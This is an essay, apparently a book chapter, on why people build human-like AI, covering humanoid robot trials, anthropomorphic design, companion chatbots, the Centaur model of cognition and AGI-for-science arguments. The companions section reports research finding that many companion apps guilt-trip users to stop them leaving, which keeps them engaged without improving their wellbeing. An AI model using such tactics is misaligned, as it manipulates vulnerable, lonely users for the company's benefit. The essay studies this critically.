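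One reader pointed out a weakness in Brooks's argument in a comment below the essay. Most researchers once expected that a machine would need some experience of the world before it could use language well, but language models managed with text alone, which Brooks admits surprised him. The woman with the match had also relied on her fingertips all her life and suddenly lost the use of them, but a machine that never had fingertips might learn to get by with cameras and readings from its motors. Brooks answered a similar comment by saying that he can find the right object in the inside pocket of his bag without seeing it. That does seem to require touch, but it is a reason to give robots better sensors rather than to give up on them. Brooks agrees, and says he objects only to the plan of learning from ordinary video alone.

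He also thinks that full-size walking robots are dangerous. People walk on springy tendons, but a typical humanoid has stiff joints and balances by driving strong motors hard. If it falls, its metal legs can swing out fast. People who have stood next to a half-size robot may underestimate the danger, because doubling every length multiplies the mass by 2³ = 8. A limb moving at the same speed then hits with eight times the energy, and a toppling robot lands with sixteen times the energy because its weight also starts twice as high. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks.

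This undermines the argument about buildings, because spaces made for human bodies usually have humans in them. A writer for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, responded that factories already fence robots off from workers, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a humanoid that could work safely outside the fence. Until then, a factory has to build an enclosure for the humanoid, even though its selling point was that it wouldn't require any rebuilding.

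### What humanoid robots could do in 2026

The best-known test took place on working car production lines. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning images and instructions into movement. Mercedes-Benz had tried it on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One DeepMind model kept track of the whole job while a second moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

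As 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out, DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96 percent figure covered, how long each took or how fast the line was running. If the figure applies to single brackets and the errors are independent, a robot filling a container with ten brackets would get all ten right only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Apptronik's chief executive, quoted by 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved the results considerably and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can do a useful factory job, but weaker evidence for giving robots a human shape, since a pair of arms on wheels could also sort brackets.

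DeepMind's earlier results varied greatly by task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that July's model did far better at removing a light bulb than at putting one in. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test, in which general language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes.

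| Test | Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, July 2026 | Apollo with multi-fingered hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| DeepMind, July 2026 | Apollo with multi-fingered hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| DeepMind, July 2026 | Apollo with multi-fingered hands | Sweeping into a dustpan | 32% |
| DeepMind, July 2026 | Two arms with simple grippers | General picking and placing | 74% |
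| DeepMind, November 2026 | Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Sorting metal brackets | 96% |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Simulated Unitree G1 | Ten household and industrial tasks | 61% |

Robots have improved very quickly since the summer. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the November model closed the lid of a toolbox 93 percent of the time and took down a hanging mug 75 percent of the time, compared with 0 and 29 percent for the model DeepMind tested it against. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into an index, on which the best systems improved more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the twelve months before. On tasks that need precision, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold after a year of no measurable progress. Playground sells robot evaluations and so gains from interest in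 robots, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every program built specifically to control robots. They looked less impressive in October. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four of them followed instructions better than specialised programs but did worse at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. It picked the pot up easily once the testers told it to use the handles, so it had evidently lacked common knowledge, which is easier to supply than a sense of touch.

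Brooks wrote in 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. A proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz doesn't refute that, because nobody has shown that it makes money. But his forecast assumed that dexterity would improve slowly, and it has improved quickly since September 2026.

### Why machines have human manners

Arms help a robot sort brackets, while polite words and a kind voice mostly affect the person it talks to. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual reasons for giving machines human manners: they make a system easier to use, especially for children, older people and people with disabilities, build trust, encourage people to follow advice, and offer comfort.

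Ease of use is the most convincing of these reasons, because almost everyone already knows how to hold a conversation. A related reason is predictability, since users can guess what a machine will do next if it consistently behaves like a polite assistant. Their guess fails when a chatbot invents a reference after an hour of sensible answers, with no change of tone.

Companies also have a commercial incentive to make machines human-like, because people who enjoy talking to a product return to it, pay for it and tell it about themselves. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta earns its money from advertising, said in a podcast interview that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen, and suggested that AI could supply some of them. He may well have meant it kindly, but the unmet demand he described would also be a large market.

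Some human manners appear in machines without anyone intending them. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they write like people unless someone trains them not to. Companies then adjust the result by asking people to rate answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Emotion* that a model trained this way learns which comforting phrases get high ratings, but not whether they comforted anybody.

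Some researchers want machines to have something like emotions, whether or not they display any. Li and colleagues define artificial emotion as internal states that influence what a system remembers and decides, and they don't claim that the system would feel anything. For instance, a robot whose battery is running low may become cautious and save energy, much as an anxious person might. An engineer could want this for purely practical reasons. Displaying emotion, however, can interfere with the work. In one experiment that Li and colleagues describe, people assembled something with a robot that apologised and showed feelings. They found it more personable than a neutral robot, but the job took them significantly longer.

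### Anthropomorphism and the uncanny valley

Designers can rely on small cues because people readily see minds in things. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In 2007 the psychologist Nicholas Epley and two colleagues proposed that people are more likely to see minds in things when human behaviour is the model that comes to mind most easily, when they badly want to predict what something will do, and when they are lonely. If they are right about loneliness, companion products have their strongest effect on the loneliest people.

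Karami and colleagues examined 2,000 ChatGPT answers from a public collection to see what a chatbot contributes to this, then wrote 100 prompts meant to bring out human-like replies. They identified 17 kinds of human-like behaviour, from apologising to expressing enthusiasm. They acknowledge that they interpreted the answers generously. For example, they counted "I see" as a reference to having a body, and "As an AI language model, I cannot" as a claim about autonomy. Half of the 2,000 answers were chosen because they contained words such as "I" and "you", so the study can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. It does show how hard the behaviour is to remove, since a chatbot still says "I" when it denies being human.

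The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people warm to a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it comes close to full resemblance and suddenly disturbs them. He called this drop in appeal the uncanny valley. His example was an artificial hand that looks real but feels cold and limp when you shake it. He advised designers to stop short of the valley and make robots appealing without trying to pass them off as people. Mori had no data and relied on intuition, but Maya Mathur and David Reichling tested his idea in 2016 with photographs of 80 real robot faces and found that people did like the nearly human ones least. A chatbot has no face that could look slightly wrong, which may be one reason human-like text spread so much faster than human-like robots.

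### Two studies of human-like design

In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, all from Google, asked 30 American tech workers what they thought "humanlike" meant, in seven focus groups held in October and November 2023. Their answers varied widely. Some mentioned the back-and-forth of conversation, others humour or creativity, and one said that ChatGPT's comma errors made it seem more human because people make the same ones. An engineer working on an AI product wondered how anyone could write guidelines for human-like AI without being able to define what it is to be human.

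Much of what the study's 30 participants said was about harm to people other than the user. One policy analyst had left a job because she couldn't keep up with identity documents forged with AI. A researcher who interviews people for her job now had to convince them that she was a person. Others worried that fluent answers hide mistakes. Only four of the 30 had worked on training models, so the study provides little evidence about why AI companies make their products human-like. But it suggests that many people who work with these products don't clearly know why they are human-like.

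Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, examined particular features one at a time. They built three versions of a text editor with an AI helper and had 48 people write with them. In the most machine-like version, the AI made suggestions only when the writer asked. In the next, it made them unprompted while the person was typing. The most human-like version added a cursor that wandered through the text, highlighted words and typed replacements letter by letter, although the AI could have inserted its changes at once without one. The researchers had watched eight colleagues edit an essay so they could imitate how people do it.

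Writers who got suggestions as they typed felt more efficient, but they were also distracted, and the suggestions often didn't fit what they were about to say. The cursor made the AI more predictable by helping writers understand what it was trying to do, and predictability is one of the reasons people give for human manners in machines. But the cursor also made writers feel watched, and some stopped writing to wait for it. The study had 48 participants and a single writing task, so its results are only a first indication.

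### Companions

For some products, the human manner is the main purpose. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, began by training a chatbot on the messages of a close friend who had died. The myth of Pygmalion and his statue suggests that people wanted artificial company long before computers existed. There is no reason to doubt that many people who build artificial companions want to help lonely people, and researchers can test whether the products do help.

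Short trials are encouraging. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues reported that a brief chat with an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as a chat with a stranger did, and more than watching online videos did. The participants attributed this to feeling heard.

Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. On average, the chatting made no significant difference to their social lives. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who chose to talk to ChatGPT the most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness may have led them to talk more. Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues varied how relationship-seeking a model was in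 trials with more than 3,500 people, and found no discernible gain in wellbeing after a month of use. People enjoyed the more relationship-seeking versions less over time but grew more attached to them.

In a 2026 trial, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues had first-semester university students in Canada text every day for two weeks with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a short journal entry. Texting another student reduced loneliness, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. Housebound people may not have a fellow student to text, and none of these trials focused on them.

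If people can become more attached to a companion without feeling any better, a company that earns money from attachment has an incentive to encourage it whether or not it helps them. In 2025, De Freitas and two colleagues collected 1,200 real goodbyes from six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty about leaving. In experiments, such replies made people stay much longer, often because they were annoyed or curious. Li, Sun and colleagues note that the sociologist Sherry Turkle has said emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship".

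### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, made the best-known argument for limits on human-like AI in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He thinks developers could soon combine fluent speech, a long memory, a consistent personality, goals of its own and claims about its feelings into a system that seems conscious in every way a user could check. He sees no evidence that today's models are conscious, but his argument hardly depends on whether they are. Because people infer minds from outward signs, he expects many to believe that such a system is conscious. Some would neglect the people around them, and others would campaign for AI rights and citizenship, further dividing an already divided society. Such a system would have to be built deliberately, so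 Suleyman asks companies not to build it and to make AI that always presents itself as AI.

Researchers who study social intelligence in machines have reached a similar conclusion in a different way. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of papers on how AI could understand people's beliefs and intentions, and ends by suggesting that human-like social intelligence perhaps shouldn't be the ultimate goal. Human reasoning about other people grew out of trust, reputation and the fear of exclusion, and AI could be useful without copying any of it.

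It is hard to say where Suleyman's proposal should draw the line, because memory and warmth make an assistant more useful and are also on his list of things that make it seem conscious. He does not object to a pleasant personality. His previous company made Pi, a chatbot whose selling point was kindness, and two months after his essay Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated character that reacts to the user's voice. It would be easy to state and check a rule against an assistant claiming to have feelings, but hard to do the same for a rule against seeming to have them.

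Some critics reply that if a machine might one day be conscious, training it to hide the signs would make it harder to find out whether it is. People who value their companions tend to say that they know what they are talking to and find it helpful anyway. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in 2024 by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 said without prompting that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A survey without a comparison group can't show that they were right, but a company that removes a companion for its users' own good should be able to justify the decision to users like them.

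Machines may be able to provide some of this comfort without pretending to be human. Since 2022, New York's state office for older people has given out ElliQ, a talking tabletop device that looks more like a lamp than a person. Its designers gave it no face, and it tells its owners that it is a robot. The office says that 95 percent of users felt less lonely, but this figure again comes without a comparison group.

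## Building a mind in order to understand the mind

Some researchers want to build a human-like mind mainly to learn from it, whereas people who build companions and factory robots want the machine to do something for them. These researchers reason that a theory of the mind written in ordinary words can have gaps that are easy to miss. For example, "People remember what matters to them" leaves out how people tell what matters, and a programmer would have to fill that gap to make a computer do the same. Once a theory is precise enough to run as a program, researchers can give the program and a person the same problem and compare them. If the program solves it, its steps are sufficient for that piece of thinking, even if people do it another way.

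Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1983 that the field had two goals. One was to get computers to do smart things so that people don't have to, and the other was to simulate people "so that we can find out how humans work" (quoted in van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, 2024).

### From thinking aloud to child-sized robots

In the late 1950s Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver. The program compared its current position with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for a step that would reduce it. Newell and Simon gave students the same logic puzzles as the program, asked them to talk while they worked, and compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. In a comparison they published in 1961, a student and the program took much the same steps. But the student sometimes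 dealt with two parts of a formula at once where the program took them one at a time, a mismatch that shows where the program needs work as a theory of human thinking.

Comparing steps as well as answers is useful because different methods can produce the same answer, which van Rooij and colleagues illustrate with sorting. Suppose two clerks put piles of exam papers in alphabetical order. One goes through the pile again and again, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The other keeps splitting the pile in half until each paper is on its own, then merges the papers back together in order. The finished piles are identical, so nobody can tell from them how either clerk worked. Timing the clerks would help, because doubling the pile makes the first take about four times as long and the second only a little more than twice as long. Psychologists use response times, errors and spoken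 reasoning in the same way, though none of these is a full record of what happens in someone's head.

Some researchers thought that a program without a body left out too much, since children learn by looking, reaching and moving about. In the 2000s a European project built iCub, a robot the size of a small child, and published the design so that other laboratories could use it to study development. In 2015 Anthony Morse and his colleagues used an iCub to study how infants connect a new word to an object that is out of sight. In their model, the robot linked the word to the object through the position its body had been in when it last saw the object. Although the robot had few of a child's abilities, the model predicted that a change of posture, such as standing up after sitting, would disrupt this learning in infants. The researchers then tested infants and found this disruption.

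### Centaur

Newell complained in 1973 that psychology was collecting findings and small theories that nobody was putting together. Two long-running programs, Soar and ACT-R, came out of the effort to build a single theory of how memory, learning and decision-making work together. Language models offered another route, in which researchers train a machine on records of what people did and let it find the patterns.

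The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each experiment by hand as text. In many of the experiments, people chose between gambling machines with unknown payouts. Others tested memory or planning. The team added adjustable numbers to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, equal to 0.15 percent of its size. They trained only the added numbers to predict each person's next choice, which took five days on one chip.

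They tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had kept out of its training, and then on experiments it had not been trained on. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third gambling machine to a task with two, and another used logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The table converts each model's scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) it gave to the choices people made.

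| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third gambling machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The comparison put the specialised models at a slight disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately and the team used one setting for everybody. The model behind the 38 percent figure was also a weak comparison, since the team had fitted it to a task with only two machines.

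When Centaur had to predict an artificial player instead of a person, its accuracy fell from 64 to 35 percent, so it had learned something particular to people. Its internal activity was also better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing one of the tasks, although nobody had trained it on brain data.

### What critics found

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues ran simple tests on Centaur. O'Grady (2025) reported in Science that it could recall up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for people, and that the researchers could prompt it to respond in a thousandth of a second. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), they object that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thought. Limited memory is one of the best-established facts in psychology, so its absence is a serious flaw in a model of the mind, though it matters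 less to someone who only wants to forecast choices in gambling tasks.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. If someone picks the left-hand machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying and then picks the right-hand one 50 times, the rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule made the choices itself, starting with the left-hand machine, it would never switch. When Centaur played a task like this, it adapted less well than plain Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The result is weaker because this test compared the models with a simple learning formula, not with real people.

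They did use human data for a second task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had found that it scored about as many points as people on the same task and explored to a similar degree. Both teams could be right, because they measured different things, but a model that stands in for people needs to reproduce the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

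In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's answers better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the answers and doesn't understand the task. But the order to answer "J" seems a poor test of understanding, because Centaur had to predict a participant's answers, and its input showed that the participant had not always answered "J". Centaur also predicted better with the real instructions than without them, so it made some use of them.

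The most basic criticism is that Centaur's success does little to explain why people are as they are. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that ACT-R and Soar rule out some kinds of behaviour. Neither allows a memory that gets easier to recall the longer it goes unused, so if people had such memories, the theories would be wrong. Centaur's method would fit those data as readily as any others. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that other language models, given only background reading about one of the tasks, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur in some cases.

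Binz accepts part of this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but an example from his team suggests how it might help researchers find one. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A different language model proposed that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This fitted the choices better than existing theories, but much worse than Centaur, so there was more to explain. The team then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted, and saw that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. The researchers combined the two strategies in a formula that matched Centaur's accuracy and that, unlike Centaur, a person can read and understand.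 This is one example with fewer than 100 participants, but it is the best evidence so far that a machine like Centaur can contribute to understanding.

### Other reasons for wanting human-like AI

Centaur's makers also hope that researchers will use it to try out experiments before paying people to take part. Ying and colleagues give simulating people as one reason to build human-like AI. Simulated people could stand in for participants, test products, or let someone rehearse a difficult conversation. Another reason is cooperation, because people can work more easily with a partner whose next move they can guess. Ying and colleagues also list scientific curiosity alongside these practical uses, and admit that nobody is sure which uses need a human-like machine most.

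All of these reasons depend on being able to tell whether a machine is human-like, and Ying and colleagues argue that current tests are bad at this. Many contain no data from people. Others use answers from several people but keep only the majority answer. If 60 people out of 100 call an action acceptable and 40 don't, a model that answers "acceptable" every time gets full marks, even though it doesn't reproduce the split in people's answers. The answer counted as correct can also conflict with people's judgments. One test labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but the people Ying and colleagues asked gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

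Tests borrowed from child psychology have other problems. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the child has to say where Sally will look. A language model's training data probably included both the story and the answer. Ying and colleagues want test-makers to record the whole spread of human answers and how confident each person is, and to use richer situations that a model can't have memorised.

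### A proof that it cannot work

Van Rooij and colleagues think the project will fail no matter how much testing improves. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but claim to prove that machine learning cannot produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer with every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with things people might do in them, free of errors, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, small enough for her computer's memory, that does slightly better than chance:

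Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If people might do 5 out of 100 possible things, chance is 5 percent, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε. She doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof then goes like this:

1. Take a puzzle made of strings of ones and zeros, each with a label of 0 or 1. You know that either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling which is the case is NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.
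2. Suppose the engineer had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh strings. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
4. The engineer's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since nothing can, she has no such method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects to the second step. A method that can learn how people behave need not be able to learn arbitrary strings of digits, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure that the method can use. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.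 Guerzhoy adds that replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the objects in photographs" throughout would leave the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to recognise those objects, which they learned to do over a decade ago.

This reply seems right, and the proof looks hard to repair without an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that have to match what people do. It would not rule out a machine that reaches human-level results in its own way, as a chess program does.

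Van Rooij and colleagues also object to "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it, and this objection doesn't depend on the proof. A parent has made a mind without learning how minds work, and a company that trains a huge network on human text may have done much the same. Van Rooij and colleagues would still use computer models as aids to thought, to test whether a proposed mechanism could work at all.

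### Whether the motive calls for a whole mind

An exact copy of a person would be about as hard to understand as the original. In 1945 Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. Da Pelo and colleagues cite the joke to show that a useful model has to leave things out. The iCub study and the formula for expert ratings each covered only a small part of the mind, and both were informative. Newell had a point that the parts affect one another, so a theory of memory may fail once attention is involved. That is a reason to join partial models, but not to make them outperform people. A model of memory that can hold 256 digits is worse for having the extra capacity.

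The frontier labs mostly want the extra capacity. Alon and colleagues observe that cognitive scientists treat a bias as evidence about how the mind works, while engineers treat it as a fault to correct. A lab that trains its model to stop making human mistakes removes what a psychologist would want to study. Helmholtz Munich, the institute where Binz works, says in its account of Centaur, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, that fundamental questions about cognition are "often not the focus in industry". A public institute has an interest in saying so, but the products the labs sell also support the claim.

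Some people at the labs do care about these questions. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has a doctorate in neuroscience, and in 2017 he and three colleagues argued that comparing AI with the brain might help explain creativity, dreams and perhaps even consciousness. One of the researchers behind Centaur works at Google DeepMind. In 2020 DeepMind researchers and neuroscientists at Harvard tested an idea from machine learning, that a system learns better if it keeps track of the whole range of rewards it might get and not only the average. In recordings of dopamine cells in mice, they found that the activity of some cells fit a prediction of large rewards and that of others a prediction of small ones, much as the idea implied. The finding came from a single learning rule and didn't require building a whole artificial brain.

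## Building a mind to speed up science and medicine

Hassabis hoped to learn about the brain from AI, but he also had a larger use in mind for a thinking machine. He told Fortune that a childhood interest in astronomy, cosmology and chess had pulled him towards AI as a way to understand the mind and the universe. After Google bought DeepMind, he described the company as an Apollo Programme for AI, IBTimes UK reported. Its slogan about solving intelligence and then everything else is short for an argument:

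1. The main thing holding back discovery is a shortage of intelligence.
2. Machines can supply intelligence cheaply.
3. Discoveries reach the people who need them.
4. So the quickest way to cure diseases, and to solve most other problems, is to build intelligent machines first.

Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year. If the premises are true, bringing cures forward by even a few years would be a strong reason to build AGI. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google colleague, Hassabis puts better health first among the benefits he hopes for. He also wants to know what time and gravity are, and says such questions have haunted him since he was a boy.

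"Everything else" can include space travel. In 2025 Hassabis told Wired that AGI should bring an era in which people colonise the galaxy, beginning in 2030. Wilkins (2025) treated this as an extraordinary claim in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*. The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away. Even a ship designed by AGI would take over forty years to get there at a tenth of the speed of light, which is far faster than any ship has travelled so far.

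### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, takes limits of this kind seriously. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most detailed case for the benefits of what he calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works for weeks without supervision and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

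Amodei then asks how much this intelligence would help. Things other than intelligence can limit research, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells take time to grow. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and ethical rules also slow research, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells.

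Amodei thinks extra intelligence would help biology a lot. By his estimate, more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

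The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers worked out what the odd bacterial sequences were for in 2005 by matching them to viral DNA in databases that had been tiny in the 1980s, so part of the delay came from a shortage of data. In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the many other oddities in bacteria that would have led a clever researcher nowhere.

Amodei's list of what the compressed century might bring includes an end to nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years. He points out that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2 percent a year, but at that pace a 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years, so a century of progress at the current rate would not be enough. He supports the lifespan figure by noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth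 century, but admits that much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

Amodei has a commercial incentive to describe AI's benefits, and he acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about them. He says that market forces will probably deliver many of the benefits anyway. If so, those benefits are a good reason to welcome the technology but a weaker reason for any particular company to build it.

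### A worked example of a bottleneck

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. Scientists spend four of those years thinking, which includes choosing a target in the body, designing molecules and interpreting results. They spend the other six waiting for cells to grow, animals to respond and patients to complete trials. Now suppose AI speeds up only the thinking.

| Speed of thinking | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
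|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 2 times faster | 2 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 10 times faster | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years |
| Instant | 0 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Even instant thinking would cut the total time by only 40 percent. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the old one, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Making thinking ten times faster already gives nine tenths of the possible saving, so a far more intelligent machine would add little. For the whole process to become ten times faster, thinking would have to take up at least 90 percent of the time originally.

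Amodei could still be right, because AI could also start many projects at once. Even if each drug still took six years, the number of new drugs per year could rise tenfold, given enough laboratories and enough patients willing to join trials. Choosing better which drugs to test would also help. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10 to 20 percent would double the number of useful drugs from the same number of trials.

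Running projects side by side doesn't help when one discovery depends on another. If each round of development takes six years, researchers can finish only one round in a decade. Amodei's argument therefore also requires faster development, and he assumes about one year per drug from start to finish. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small effect. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients.

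His example is the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which he says were approved in nine months and arguably should have taken two. They also illustrate the bottleneck, because Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and testing and manufacture took nearly all the rest of the year. Even so, the trials were quick, because the virus was spreading so fast that enough participants caught it within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease could take many years to collect enough cases.

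A reader commenting at Asimov Press argued that nobody would need 15 years of studies if every patient were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a new drug. That is a fair point about the drug's benefit, but some harms appear late. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage, and researchers did not connect it with a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971.

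### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematics is a good place to test whether intelligence limits discovery, because a mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells or patients. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. One result shows that even a rough answer to the closest vector problem, a puzzle related to encryption, is hard to compute. Another proves that any formula for the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, must have at least a certain length. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a much stronger statement about the permanent that had been open since the late 1970s.

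The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found in September, after 88 hours of work, that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents described a vortex that gets narrower and longer as it spins faster.

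In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from nearly every area of mathematics. One result shows that no computer program can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions.

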